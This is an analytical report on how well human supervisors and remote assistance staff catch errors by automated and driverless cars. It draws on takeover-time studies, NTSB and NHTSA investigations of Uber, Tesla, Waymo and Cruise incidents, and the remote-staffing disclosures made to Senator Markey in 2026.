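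*Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) applies this argument to people who supervise Level 2 cars. It compares the driver to someone whose teammate has all the instructions and may stop working at any moment without notice. That person must then finish the job immediately and takes the blame for any failure. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure how often supervision fails, but it shows why "the driver should have been watching" doesn't fully explain a crash.

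### How long a takeover takes

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In each study the car drove itself, with the person's hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals, until a warning sounded or a hazard appeared. The average time from then until the person braked, steered or pressed a button was 2.72 seconds, and the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

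At 30 metres per second, or 67 miles an hour, a car covers

30 × 2.72 ≈ 82 metres

in the average takeover time. If the driver then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs another 75 metres to stop.

| Test condition | Average takeover time | Distance covered at 30 m/s | Distance including braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 2.72 s | 82 m | 157 m |
| High urgency | 2.25 s | 68 m | 143 m |
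| Low urgency | 3.95 s | 119 m | 194 m |
| No device in the hand | 2.54 s | 76 m | 151 m |
| Device in the hand | 3.61 s | 108 m | 183 m |

Part of the delay is voluntary. People took 1.35 seconds longer when the experiment gave them more time, presumably because they could look around first. The averages therefore understate how fast people can react in an emergency.

In other ways, the averages are probably optimistic. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and the participants knew that they were in an experiment. Practice also made people a second faster the second time they took over, but an owner whose car has driven faultlessly for a year before the first emergency has had no such practice.

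Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that averages also hide the slowest drivers. If individual takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds with a standard deviation of 1 second, and had the long tail of slow responses typical of reaction times, one driver in 100 would take nearly 6 seconds. The car would travel about 175 metres before that driver did anything. Martens and Zhang add that their analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well, so a driver who swerved into the next lane after one second would be rated excellent.

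Gold, Happee and Bengler (2018), in *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles*, built a statistical model from 753 simulated takeovers and checked it against 729 more, most of them from experiments by unrelated researchers. The model accurately predicted both takeover time and the probability of a crash. The time available, traffic density and previous practice had strong effects, while the driver's age and what the driver had been doing made little difference. That seems to conflict with the large effect of hand-held devices in the pooled studies. But Zhang and colleagues note that all the experiments behind the model used the same hazard, two crashed vehicles blocking the lane, so its results may not apply to other emergencies.

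A warning helps in every analysis, though the size of the benefit is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues found that, within experiments that compared responses with and without a takeover request, people responded 0.58 seconds sooner with one. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies at Levels 2 and 3, puts the reduction in takeover time at 64.7%. Neither figure captures the worst case, in which the car gives no warning and the driver doesn't notice the hazard, because a driver who never takes over has no takeover time to average.

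### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

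The car was travelling at 45 miles an hour, and its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software tracked her until the crash but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. According to KPBS (2019), investigators found that its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software recognised a bicycle moving into the car's path, too late to brake safely. Uber had designed the system not to make an emergency stop at that point and to rely on the operator instead. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking.

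The operator was looking down towards her phone until about one second before the impact, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least to hit her at a lower speed.

The takeover studies support that conclusion. At 45 miles an hour, the car covered about 113 metres in 5.6 seconds. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, it would have needed about 34 metres to stop. An operator who saw Herzberg when the sensors did, and responded in the 2.54 seconds typical of people with nothing in their hands, would have stopped after about 85 metres. One who took the 3.61 seconds typical of people holding a device would have stopped after about 106 metres, just in time. But the people in those studies were responding to a warning or an obvious hazard. Uber's operator had no warning, and she would have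 had to spot a pedestrian at night on a route her car was driving for the second time that evening.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and called it a typical effect of automation complacency. It also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and having no adequate measures against complacency. Streetsblog USA reports that Uber had cut the number of test drivers in each car from two to one five months before the crash. A second person might have watched the road or told the operator to put the phone away.

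The case shows how heavily Uber relied on one person's attention after disabling the automatic systems that might have made up for a lapse. It doesn't show that human supervision always fails. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* describes 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in automated mode, and in one of them a safety driver took control to avoid a head-on collision.

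### Supervised cars on the road in 2025 and 2026

Uber could at least choose, train and film its operators. Tesla's customers supervise the company's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software, or FSD, in their own cars without special training. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using the software had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road. Ott reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that the number of incidents rose from 58 to 62 by December. Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times. Regulators say many drivers in the accidents reported no warning before the car behaved erratically. Both statements can be true because a Level 2 car does not have to warn the driver of its mistakes.

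A second investigation concerns fog, sun glare and dust. NHTSA opened it in October 2024, after a Tesla using the software killed a pedestrian, and in March 2026 extended it to more than 3.2 million cars. The software is supposed to detect when its cameras can't see well and alert the driver. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* says regulators have evidence that it can fail to do this, and that some drivers who crashed weren't warned in time. A missing alert matters much more to drivers who have come to rely on alerts, since those who are watching closely should see the fog through the windscreen themselves.

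Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that the case is now an "engineering analysis", which means NHTSA has found enough to suggest the problem may be real and significant. The agency was looking at nine crashes and had not yet found a defect.

Outsiders can learn little from the fatal crashes because Tesla's reports on them are heavily redacted. In October 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) described a crash in which a Tesla crossed a highway median and killed a man. Tesla's data showed driver assistance was on. A month later, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more deaths in federal records. "Engaged" means the software was running. It doesn't show whether the software caused the crash, or whether the driver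 noticed the danger and tried to intervene.

Courts have begun to divide the blame between drivers and manufacturers. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found a driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash in 2019. The driver was using Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system, and was reaching for a phone he had dropped. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. The verdict concerned only one crash and an older product, but the jury evidently did not accept that the driver's inattention cleared Tesla of responsibility.

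Carmakers respond to inattention mainly with driver monitoring systems, which use a camera or a steering-wheel sensor to detect it and then sound an alarm. Canellas and Haga note that Uber added such a system after the Tempe crash. In 2024 the insurers' institute IIHS rated 14 partly automated systems on how well they kept drivers attentive, and rated 11 poor, two marginal and one acceptable. It also said that year that it had found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

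Better monitoring would probably have helped in Tempe, where the operator kept looking down. It can increase *d*, the chance of noticing an error in time, by keeping the driver's eyes on the road. But camera footage can't show whether the driver has understood the scene, just as a neat column of readings didn't show whether a factory operator had thought about them.

### When the car has to give notice

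Level 3 systems are meant to avoid the attention problem by telling the driver when to take over. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, requires the car to bring itself to a stop if the driver ignores a request to take over. Unless the car has a severe fault, it must wait at least ten seconds after the request before it starts to stop.

Ten seconds is longer than the average takeover takes. Zhang and colleagues cite one review that found less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another that judged 10 seconds adequate. But at 30 metres per second the car travels 300 metres in 10 seconds, so it must either recognise the problem from that far away or keep driving safely until the person is ready. It can give enough warning of the end of a motorway, which is on the map, but not of a lorry tyre that comes loose 60 metres ahead, so the regulation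 requires the car to make an emergency manoeuvre by itself when a collision is imminent. Bainbridge similarly concluded that factories need a reliable automatic response to any failure that can unfold within a few seconds, and that if engineers can't build one and the possible harm is unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant.

A Level 3 car therefore has to be nearly as capable as a driverless one within its design domain. The driver helps mainly when the car detects that it has reached the edge of that domain. If the car misses a danger, its driver is less likely than a Level 2 driver to notice it, because a Level 3 driver may legally be watching a film.

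Few people own a Level 3 car. In spring 2026 Land Line described Mercedes' Drive Pilot as the only system above Level 2 that American consumers could buy, and it was authorised only on certain roads in California and Nevada. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, lists only one company with a permit to deploy Level 3 cars in the state. So there is very little evidence on how ordinary owners respond to takeover requests after months of use, and the evidence for the ten-second rule still comes mostly from simulators.

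### What trained safety drivers prevented

Crash records show only the cases where supervision failed, because a successful takeover usually means there is no crash to report. Waymo's takeover simulations, described earlier, also include the successful takeovers.

Schwall and colleagues ran them for *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, which covers 6.1 million miles that the company's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel. For each takeover, they followed these steps:

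1. They gave the same version of the software the car's position and speed just before the takeover, along with the sensor recordings, and simulated where it would have driven next.
2. They checked whether the simulated car ever overlapped with the recorded positions of other road users.
3. If it did, they replaced the recorded movement of the other road user with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision.
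4. If the two still touched, they counted a contact and estimated how severe it would have been.

The third step prevents false alarms. For example, the software may start to slow for a pedestrian on the pavement, but the operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross and drives on. The car behind never slows down in the recording, so it would run into the simulated Waymo. If the Waymo had really slowed, the driver behind would probably have braked too.

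In 27 cases the simulated car touched something that the real car had avoided. Cars with operators on board had 19 real contacts over the same distance, so the operators prevented 27 of 46 contacts, or about 59%. Most of the 19 were rear-end collisions, usually with another vehicle hitting a Waymo car from behind, and an operator can do little about those.

Some of the prevented crashes would have been serious. Late one night a car came towards a Waymo vehicle in the wrong lane. In the simulation, the software braked to a stop and the other car hit it at 29 miles an hour. In another case a tractor-trailer ignored a stop sign, and the software slowed from 44 to 31 miles an hour before the simulated collision. In both cases the software had recognised the danger and was braking hard, but the operator avoided contact altogether. This is good evidence that a trained, attentive person can prevent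 some crashes that a capable system would not.

The figure of 27 still depends on how the simulated road users react. Waymo can check on closed test tracks that the simulated car brakes like the real one, as *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* explains, but it has to model other people's behaviour. For the wrong-way driver, Schwall and colleagues assumed that someone so impaired or tired would not have swerved. If the driver would have swerved, the operator may not have prevented a collision. Waymo's models also gave only one response to each situation, although real people's responses vary.

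The results also fit Bainbridge's warning. The operators prevented one contact about every 226,000 miles. Someone who supervised a car for 1,000 miles a week would prevent one roughly every four years, and would have to stay alert the whole time in between. Waymo could train its operators and monitor their work. A private owner who drives 12,000 miles a year would prevent one contact in almost 19 years.

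### What disengagement counts measure

Until 2026, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their disengagements every year. The state counted a disengagement if the technology failed or if the test driver had to take immediate control for safety. People often ranked the companies by miles per disengagement.

Waymo's study shows that the raw number of disengagements is a poor measure of danger. It counted every time automated driving ended, a broader definition than California's, and over 99.9% of those disengagements would not have led to any contact. The 27 that would have were therefore among at least 27,000. The total mostly reflects how cautious the drivers were and what the company instructed them to do.

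An invented example shows how misleading a ranking can be. Suppose two companies each test their cars in 100,000 situations.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the policy | 10 | 20 |
| Errors the test driver catches | 9 | 10 |
| Sound decisions the test driver overrides | 90 | 20 |
| Total disengagements | 99 | 30 |
| Errors nobody catches | 1 | 10 |

Company B reports less than a third as many disengagements as Company A, but its policy makes twice as many errors and its drivers miss half of them. Company A could report fewer disengagements by telling its drivers to intervene less often, which would make its testing more dangerous. Companies also test on different roads, and a thousand miles of empty highway produces fewer takeovers than a thousand miles in central San Francisco.

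California stopped requiring these reports under rules it adopted on 28 April 2026. The state Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* says the reports did not provide "meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report their total mileage, cases in which a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to move it, and certain system failures. During testing they must also report hard braking on roads with a limit of 35 miles an hour or more, a count they can't lower by telling their drivers to intervene less. Braking counts as hard if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for half a second or longer.

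California still relies on safety drivers. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test a light vehicle for 50,000 miles with a safety driver before it may test without one. That distance would reveal a very poor system. But a system as good as Waymo's in 2019 would have about an 80% chance of covering it without a takeover that prevented a contact, and a system that needed such takeovers twice as often would still have a 64% chance.

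The new failure reports also have a gap. They cover only takeovers in response to a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably, a measure companies had asked for in place of disengagements. If a test driver takes over because software that is running normally has mistaken a flood for a puddle, the company may be able to argue that nothing malfunctioned, so it has nothing to report.

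## How much driverless cars still depend on remote staff

A driverless taxi has no test driver to step in if the software mistakes a flood for a puddle. Remote staff can help, sometimes from another continent, but companies long said little about what these staff do. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a senator from Massachusetts, sent questions to seven American developers of driverless vehicles, and his office published the replies together. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, replied in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). The other replies came from May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox.

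### One request for help

Waymo's letter gives the fullest account of remote assistance, and most of the others describe much the same sequence:

1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure. It may keep driving, slow down or stop, and its own software stays in control.
2. The car sends a question. The company's system assigns it to a free agent who has passed a test for that kind of question.
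3. The agent looks at the scene through the car's cameras, then answers the question, approves a plan that the car has proposed, or suggests another path.
4. The car compares the advice with what its sensors show at that moment, and follows it, waits or rejects it.
5. The agent returns to the pool and takes the next request, usually from a different car.

Waymo says its remote agents answer a car's request within seconds on average, and that the car usually resolves the question itself before the answer arrives. In one of Waymo's examples, an agent suggested a path, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter it. Some requests are unrelated to driving, such as checking whether a passenger has left the car dirty.

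When a Waymo car asks a remote agent for help, the connection accounts for little of the wait. The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to Waymo's American centres, in which time a car going 30 miles an hour travels 2 metres. The delay to centres abroad is 250 milliseconds, or just over 3 metres. If the agent needs five seconds to understand the scene and answer, the car travels 67 metres in that time. Waymo therefore says that these requests are not meant for avoiding imminent collisions, which the car must do alone.

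Unlike a supervisor, Waymo's remote agents watch a car only when it requests help, so they can't catch a mistake the car hasn't detected. Waymo's report on its freeway work-zone recall, published by NHTSA (2026), lists "failing to recognize the construction zone" among the possible causes. A car that makes this mistake has nothing to trigger a request for help.

Requesting help more often would catch more of a car's mistakes, but it would also give remote staff more chances to make their own. Suppose that a car without help would make mistakes in 10 of every 100,000 situations. It requests help in 1,000 of them, including six of those ten. If the staff answer 99% of requests correctly, they prevent about six mistakes but give wrong answers in about ten situations that the car would have handled correctly without help. The total rises from 10 mistakes to about 14 if the car follows every answer,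 but falls to about five if it rejects nine out of ten of those harmful answers. Remote advice therefore makes this car safer only if the car can often detect bad advice.

### A wrong answer in Austin

Every company assured Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin, Texas, that casts doubt on this.

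On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo taxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus. The taxi sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The taxi then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt. This account comes from a preliminary NTSB report, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

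The taxi had acted correctly until it received the advice. It could have rejected a path that led into a cyclist, because its own sensors would have detected the cyclist. But it had asked about something it was unsure of, so it had little basis for overruling the answer. The same problem arises in Koopman's example of an agent who gets the colour of a traffic light wrong.

One remedy would be to ask two agents and let the car move only if both say "No". As with duplicate sensors, this helps less if both tend to be wrong at the same time, which is likely when they are looking at the same unclear picture. The second check would also take more staff time and keep the car stopped longer.

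### Did the software fix work?

Remote advice was only part of the school bus problem. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, after a media report of a Waymo car passing a school bus in Atlanta. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo said that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus could drive on before the bus's signals were off. The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles that had already received new software.

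School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Waymo told the Austin school district on 5 November that its software update was in place, and that the district counted five more violations by 20 November. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test, but violations continued, reaching a total of 24 by mid-January. Waymo declined the district's request to keep its cars off the road when school buses were running. According to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (2026), children were visible in seven of the first 22 videos.

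Human drivers illegally passed Austin's school buses more than 7,000 times over the same period, far more often than Waymo's cars did. An assistant police chief said that about 98% of people cited did not receive a second citation (FOX 7 Austin, *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, 2026). Comparing repeat violations is a little unfair to Waymo, because a fleet meets many more buses than one person does. But the cars share their software, so a correction should have reached all of them at once, and it evidently did not work in every case.

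In March 2026 the NTSB added another Austin incident to its inquiries, as Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports. On 9 November NHTSA began reviewing whether the recall had fixed the fault in 2,895 cars. It said that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time.

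The first fix therefore did not stop the violations, though later changes may have worked better. The January case also shows that improving the driving software isn't enough if a remote worker then gives the car a wrong answer.

### What the companies disclosed

Markey's 14 questions covered how often staff help the cars, where the staff work, their qualifications and how long signals take to reach them. The table combines the companies' letters with later replies in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 31 March 2026).

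| Company | One-way signal delay | Where staff work | Can staff drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Texas, Pennsylvania | No |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | Michigan | No |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back | Nevada | No |
| Nuro | 200 ms | United States | No |
| Tesla | Not given | Texas, California | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | No, but some can prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph |
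| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | United States | No |

None of the seven companies disclosed how often its staff intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said the raw number of requests is not very informative, since most need no answer. May Mobility said companies measure this differently, so the numbers could be misleading. These are reasonable objections to ranking companies by the figures, as California's experience with disengagements showed, but weaker reasons for publishing nothing, because a company could report its requests by type and explain how it counts them.

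Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now. This suggests that its software has become better at getting around them, but it doesn't show whether the total number of remote interactions has fallen.

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote advice. Delay should matter less for advice, because a car that controls its own brakes can react if the scene changes while it waits.

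Delay matters more for Tesla, whose staff may take direct control of a stopped car if other measures have failed. They can then drive it at up to 10 miles an hour, or about 4.5 metres per second. If the picture took 300 milliseconds to arrive and the command to brake took another 300, the car would travel 2.7 metres in addition to the distance it covered while the person reacted. The low speed limits the danger, but Tesla gave no figures for delay. Waymo's tool is much more restricted. It would move a stopped car a short distance, at fixed steering angles, to get it off a fast road, and Waymo says it had never used the tool outside training.

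About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. Markey objects that they may not know American road rules and that distance slows communication. The delay matters little, because it adds about a tenth of a second to the seconds a person takes to answer. Unfamiliarity with the rules is a more serious concern, because rules about school buses differ between countries. Waymo says it trains these agents on local rules and leaves complex emergencies to staff in the United States. The agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan, so working abroad does not explain that mistake.

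### How many cars per agent?

In Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company gives a figure of about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That makes

3,000 / 70 ≈ 43 cars per agent.

If only half of the cars were on the road, there would be about 21 per agent instead of 43. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* describes the agents as "overseeing" the fleet, but by Waymo's account no agent is watching even 21 cars.

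Distance is a better basis for judging the workload. With 70 agents on duty at all times, staff work 11,760 hours a week while the cars drive just over 4 million miles, or about 340 miles per agent-hour. An agent would receive a request about every nine minutes if cars asked for help every 50 miles, and about every 48 seconds if they asked every 4.5 miles. Even the second rate might be manageable if the cars resolved most of their questions before an agent answered, so the staffing figures aren't enough to determine how often Waymo's cars need help.

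Cruise was more forthcoming. In November 2023, it told CNBC that its cars began a remote session every four to five miles and that it had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Kyle Vogt, then its chief executive, wrote that the cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time. On those figures, an assistant would have been busy for 30% to 80% of a shift. The figures come from a company that has since left the taxi business, and Waymo says its own requests per mile have fallen considerably over time.

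Chinese companies may use remote staff differently. Changing Lanes, a newsletter that defends Waymo's system, contrasts it with those of Baidu and WeRide, whose remote staff it says can operate cars directly. A count of "remote staff" can therefore include people who do quite different jobs.

### When every car asks at once

A company can serve many cars with few remote staff because the cars rarely need help at the same moment. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2020), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, studied how many staff a remote centre needs when requests arrive in batches. They had in mind a car that sends many possible futures to several people at once, so that it has advice ready for whichever one occurs. They found that remote centres could be much more efficient than putting a safety driver in every car.

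Suppose that 70 agents serve 1,000 cars and that each request takes an agent 30 seconds. The agents can then answer 140 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends a request about once every 20 minutes, which makes 50 requests a minute and keeps 25 agents busy on average. If the requests are independent, the number of busy agents will typically vary by about five in either direction and would practically never reach 70.

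Now the power fails in a city with 600 of the cars, and each one asks for help after every two minutes of driving. The other 400 cars still need 20 answers a minute, leaving 120 for the city. With 600 cars sharing 120 answers a minute, each car gets one every

600 / 120 = 5 minutes.

The car drives for two of the five minutes and waits for the other three. At any moment about 360 cars are standing still, many of them at junctions, even though none has broken down and every agent is working at full speed.

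Doubling the staff would almost remove the queue in this example, and so would letting the cars handle more dark traffic lights alone. If each car requested help only once every eight minutes of driving, the original 70 agents could keep up, and about 35 cars would be waiting at a time. But nobody would then check the decisions that the cars stopped sending to staff.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to a large part of San Francisco. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and the surge in requests created a backlog that added to the congestion. School Transportation News' *Autonomous Vehicle Implications* (2026) reports that hundreds of the cars halted. *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026), from the news aggregator Head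 Topics, reports that staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand and that an emergency vehicle was stuck for 40 minutes.

San Francisco had further jams on 4 July 2026. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes them as the most notorious of a series of incidents in which Waymo's cars stalled, ran out of battery or needed towing. More remote agents would not have solved all of this, because they can't recharge or tow a car from a distance. A fleet also needs people nearby who can reach and move stranded cars.

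Companies can prepare for a surge in requests by adding staff or reducing the number of cars. Zoox says it monitors how busy its agents are and can call in more, pass requests to another centre or take cars out of service. Waymo also shifts work between centres. But these measures have to take effect within minutes, before the first stranded cars block the rest.

### When the fallback does the harm

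The companies say that if remote staff don't answer or the connection fails, the car can bring itself to a safe state, often by pulling over. A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed that pulling over can be dangerous. A human driver hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

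Engineers hired to investigate for Cruise found that the software had mistaken the collision for an impact on the side of the car. Clearing the lane would have been sensible after a minor side impact. The manoeuvre worked as designed and was meant to reduce risk, but here it caused further injury. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they behaved after a collision. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, alleging among other things that the company had at first shown officials video that ended before the dragging. General Motors, Cruise's owner, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

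Remote staff might have prevented the second injury if the car had waited for their permission to move, and if a camera or microphone had revealed that the woman was underneath. But waiting after a collision isn't always safe, because a car that stops on a railway crossing has to leave quickly.

In January 2026 a Waymo taxi hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The NTSB reports that the car stopped in its lane almost immediately, and that an agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. A person therefore had time to assess the scene before the car moved on. But Waymo told Markey in a letter that its cars are designed to pull over after detecting a collision, "with or without" an agent's confirmation of the collision. Waymo doesn't explain in the letter how a car first makes sure that nobody is underneath it.

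### Does help keep the service running, or keep people safe?

The companies present remote help mainly as a way to keep trips moving. Aurora says its lorry should be just as safe if no remote worker answers, because it can pull off the road by itself. If the companies are right, removing the staff would leave more vehicles stranded but would not cause more crashes.

Markey's office sees the same arrangement as evidence that the cars depend on people. It points out that the companies' reply assumes a car can always reach a safe place without advice from remote staff. In his letter to the regulator, however, Markey (2026) accepts that the staff "may, in fact, be an important redundancy mechanism".

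The companies' reading fits sudden hazards better, because a remote answer that takes seconds can't stop a car from hitting someone who steps into the road. But when a stopped car needs help deciding whether to go, for example at a school bus, a railway crossing or the scene of a fire, the answer can prevent harm or cause it. The power cut also shows that poor service can endanger other people when stopped taxis delay an emergency vehicle.

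Better data could show how much remote staff contribute to safety. Waymo already simulates what its software would have done if a test driver had not taken over. It could also simulate requests for remote help, with and without the staff's answer. The help kept someone safe if the car drove into danger without the answer, but only kept the service running if the car just waited longer.

The sample would have to be large. If 3,000 replayed requests produced no collision, then by the rule of three, agents could still be preventing a collision in as many as one in every 1,000 requests. If Waymo's cars asked for help every 10 miles, they would make about 400,000 requests a week, and agents could be preventing as many as 400 collisions a week. A computer could replay far more than 3,000 requests, though the result would depend on how realistically the simulated road users behaved.

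Companies would also need to publish how often remote agents give wrong answers, how often the cars reject those answers, and how long cars wait for help on average days and on the worst ones. Records of requests would still omit cases where a car should have asked for help and didn't, so investigators would have to look for those in crash reports, traffic citations and the cars' own logs.

Almost no information about how much driverless cars depend on remote staff is public. Motional told Senator Ed Markey that remote assistance had never caused or contributed to a crash or near miss involving its cars. Waymo declined to give him the details he requested about such incidents, although it says it publishes its crash descriptions without redactions.

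### Rules made and proposed in 2026

In March, Senator Edward J. Markey announced that he was preparing a bill to set standards for remote staff's locations, qualifications and connection delays, and to require companies to report on the staff's work (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). He also asked NHTSA to investigate. Republican Representative Buddy Carter had separately asked the transport department to look into Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines, according to Business Day.

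In July Kevin Mullin, a Democratic congressman from the San Francisco area, proposed a bill to set federal standards that would stop driverless cars from obstructing emergency crews, entering crime scenes and blocking junctions. DiFeliciantonio (2026) reports in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* that the city's mayor, who had earlier welcomed Waymo, supported the bill.

California has gone further than Congress. The rules it adopted in April require companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. This helps a firefighter whose way is blocked, but it doesn't limit how long a car may wait for remote staff to respond. The new UN regulation also leaves detailed standards for remote help to be written later.

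Limits on delay and on where remote staff work are easy to write and check, but they probably would not have prevented the mistake in Austin, where the agent was in the United States and the car was stopped. Testing whether a car can reject a wrong answer from an agent would address that failure more directly. A regulator could also require each company to rehearse a citywide power cut and publish how long its cars waited for help.
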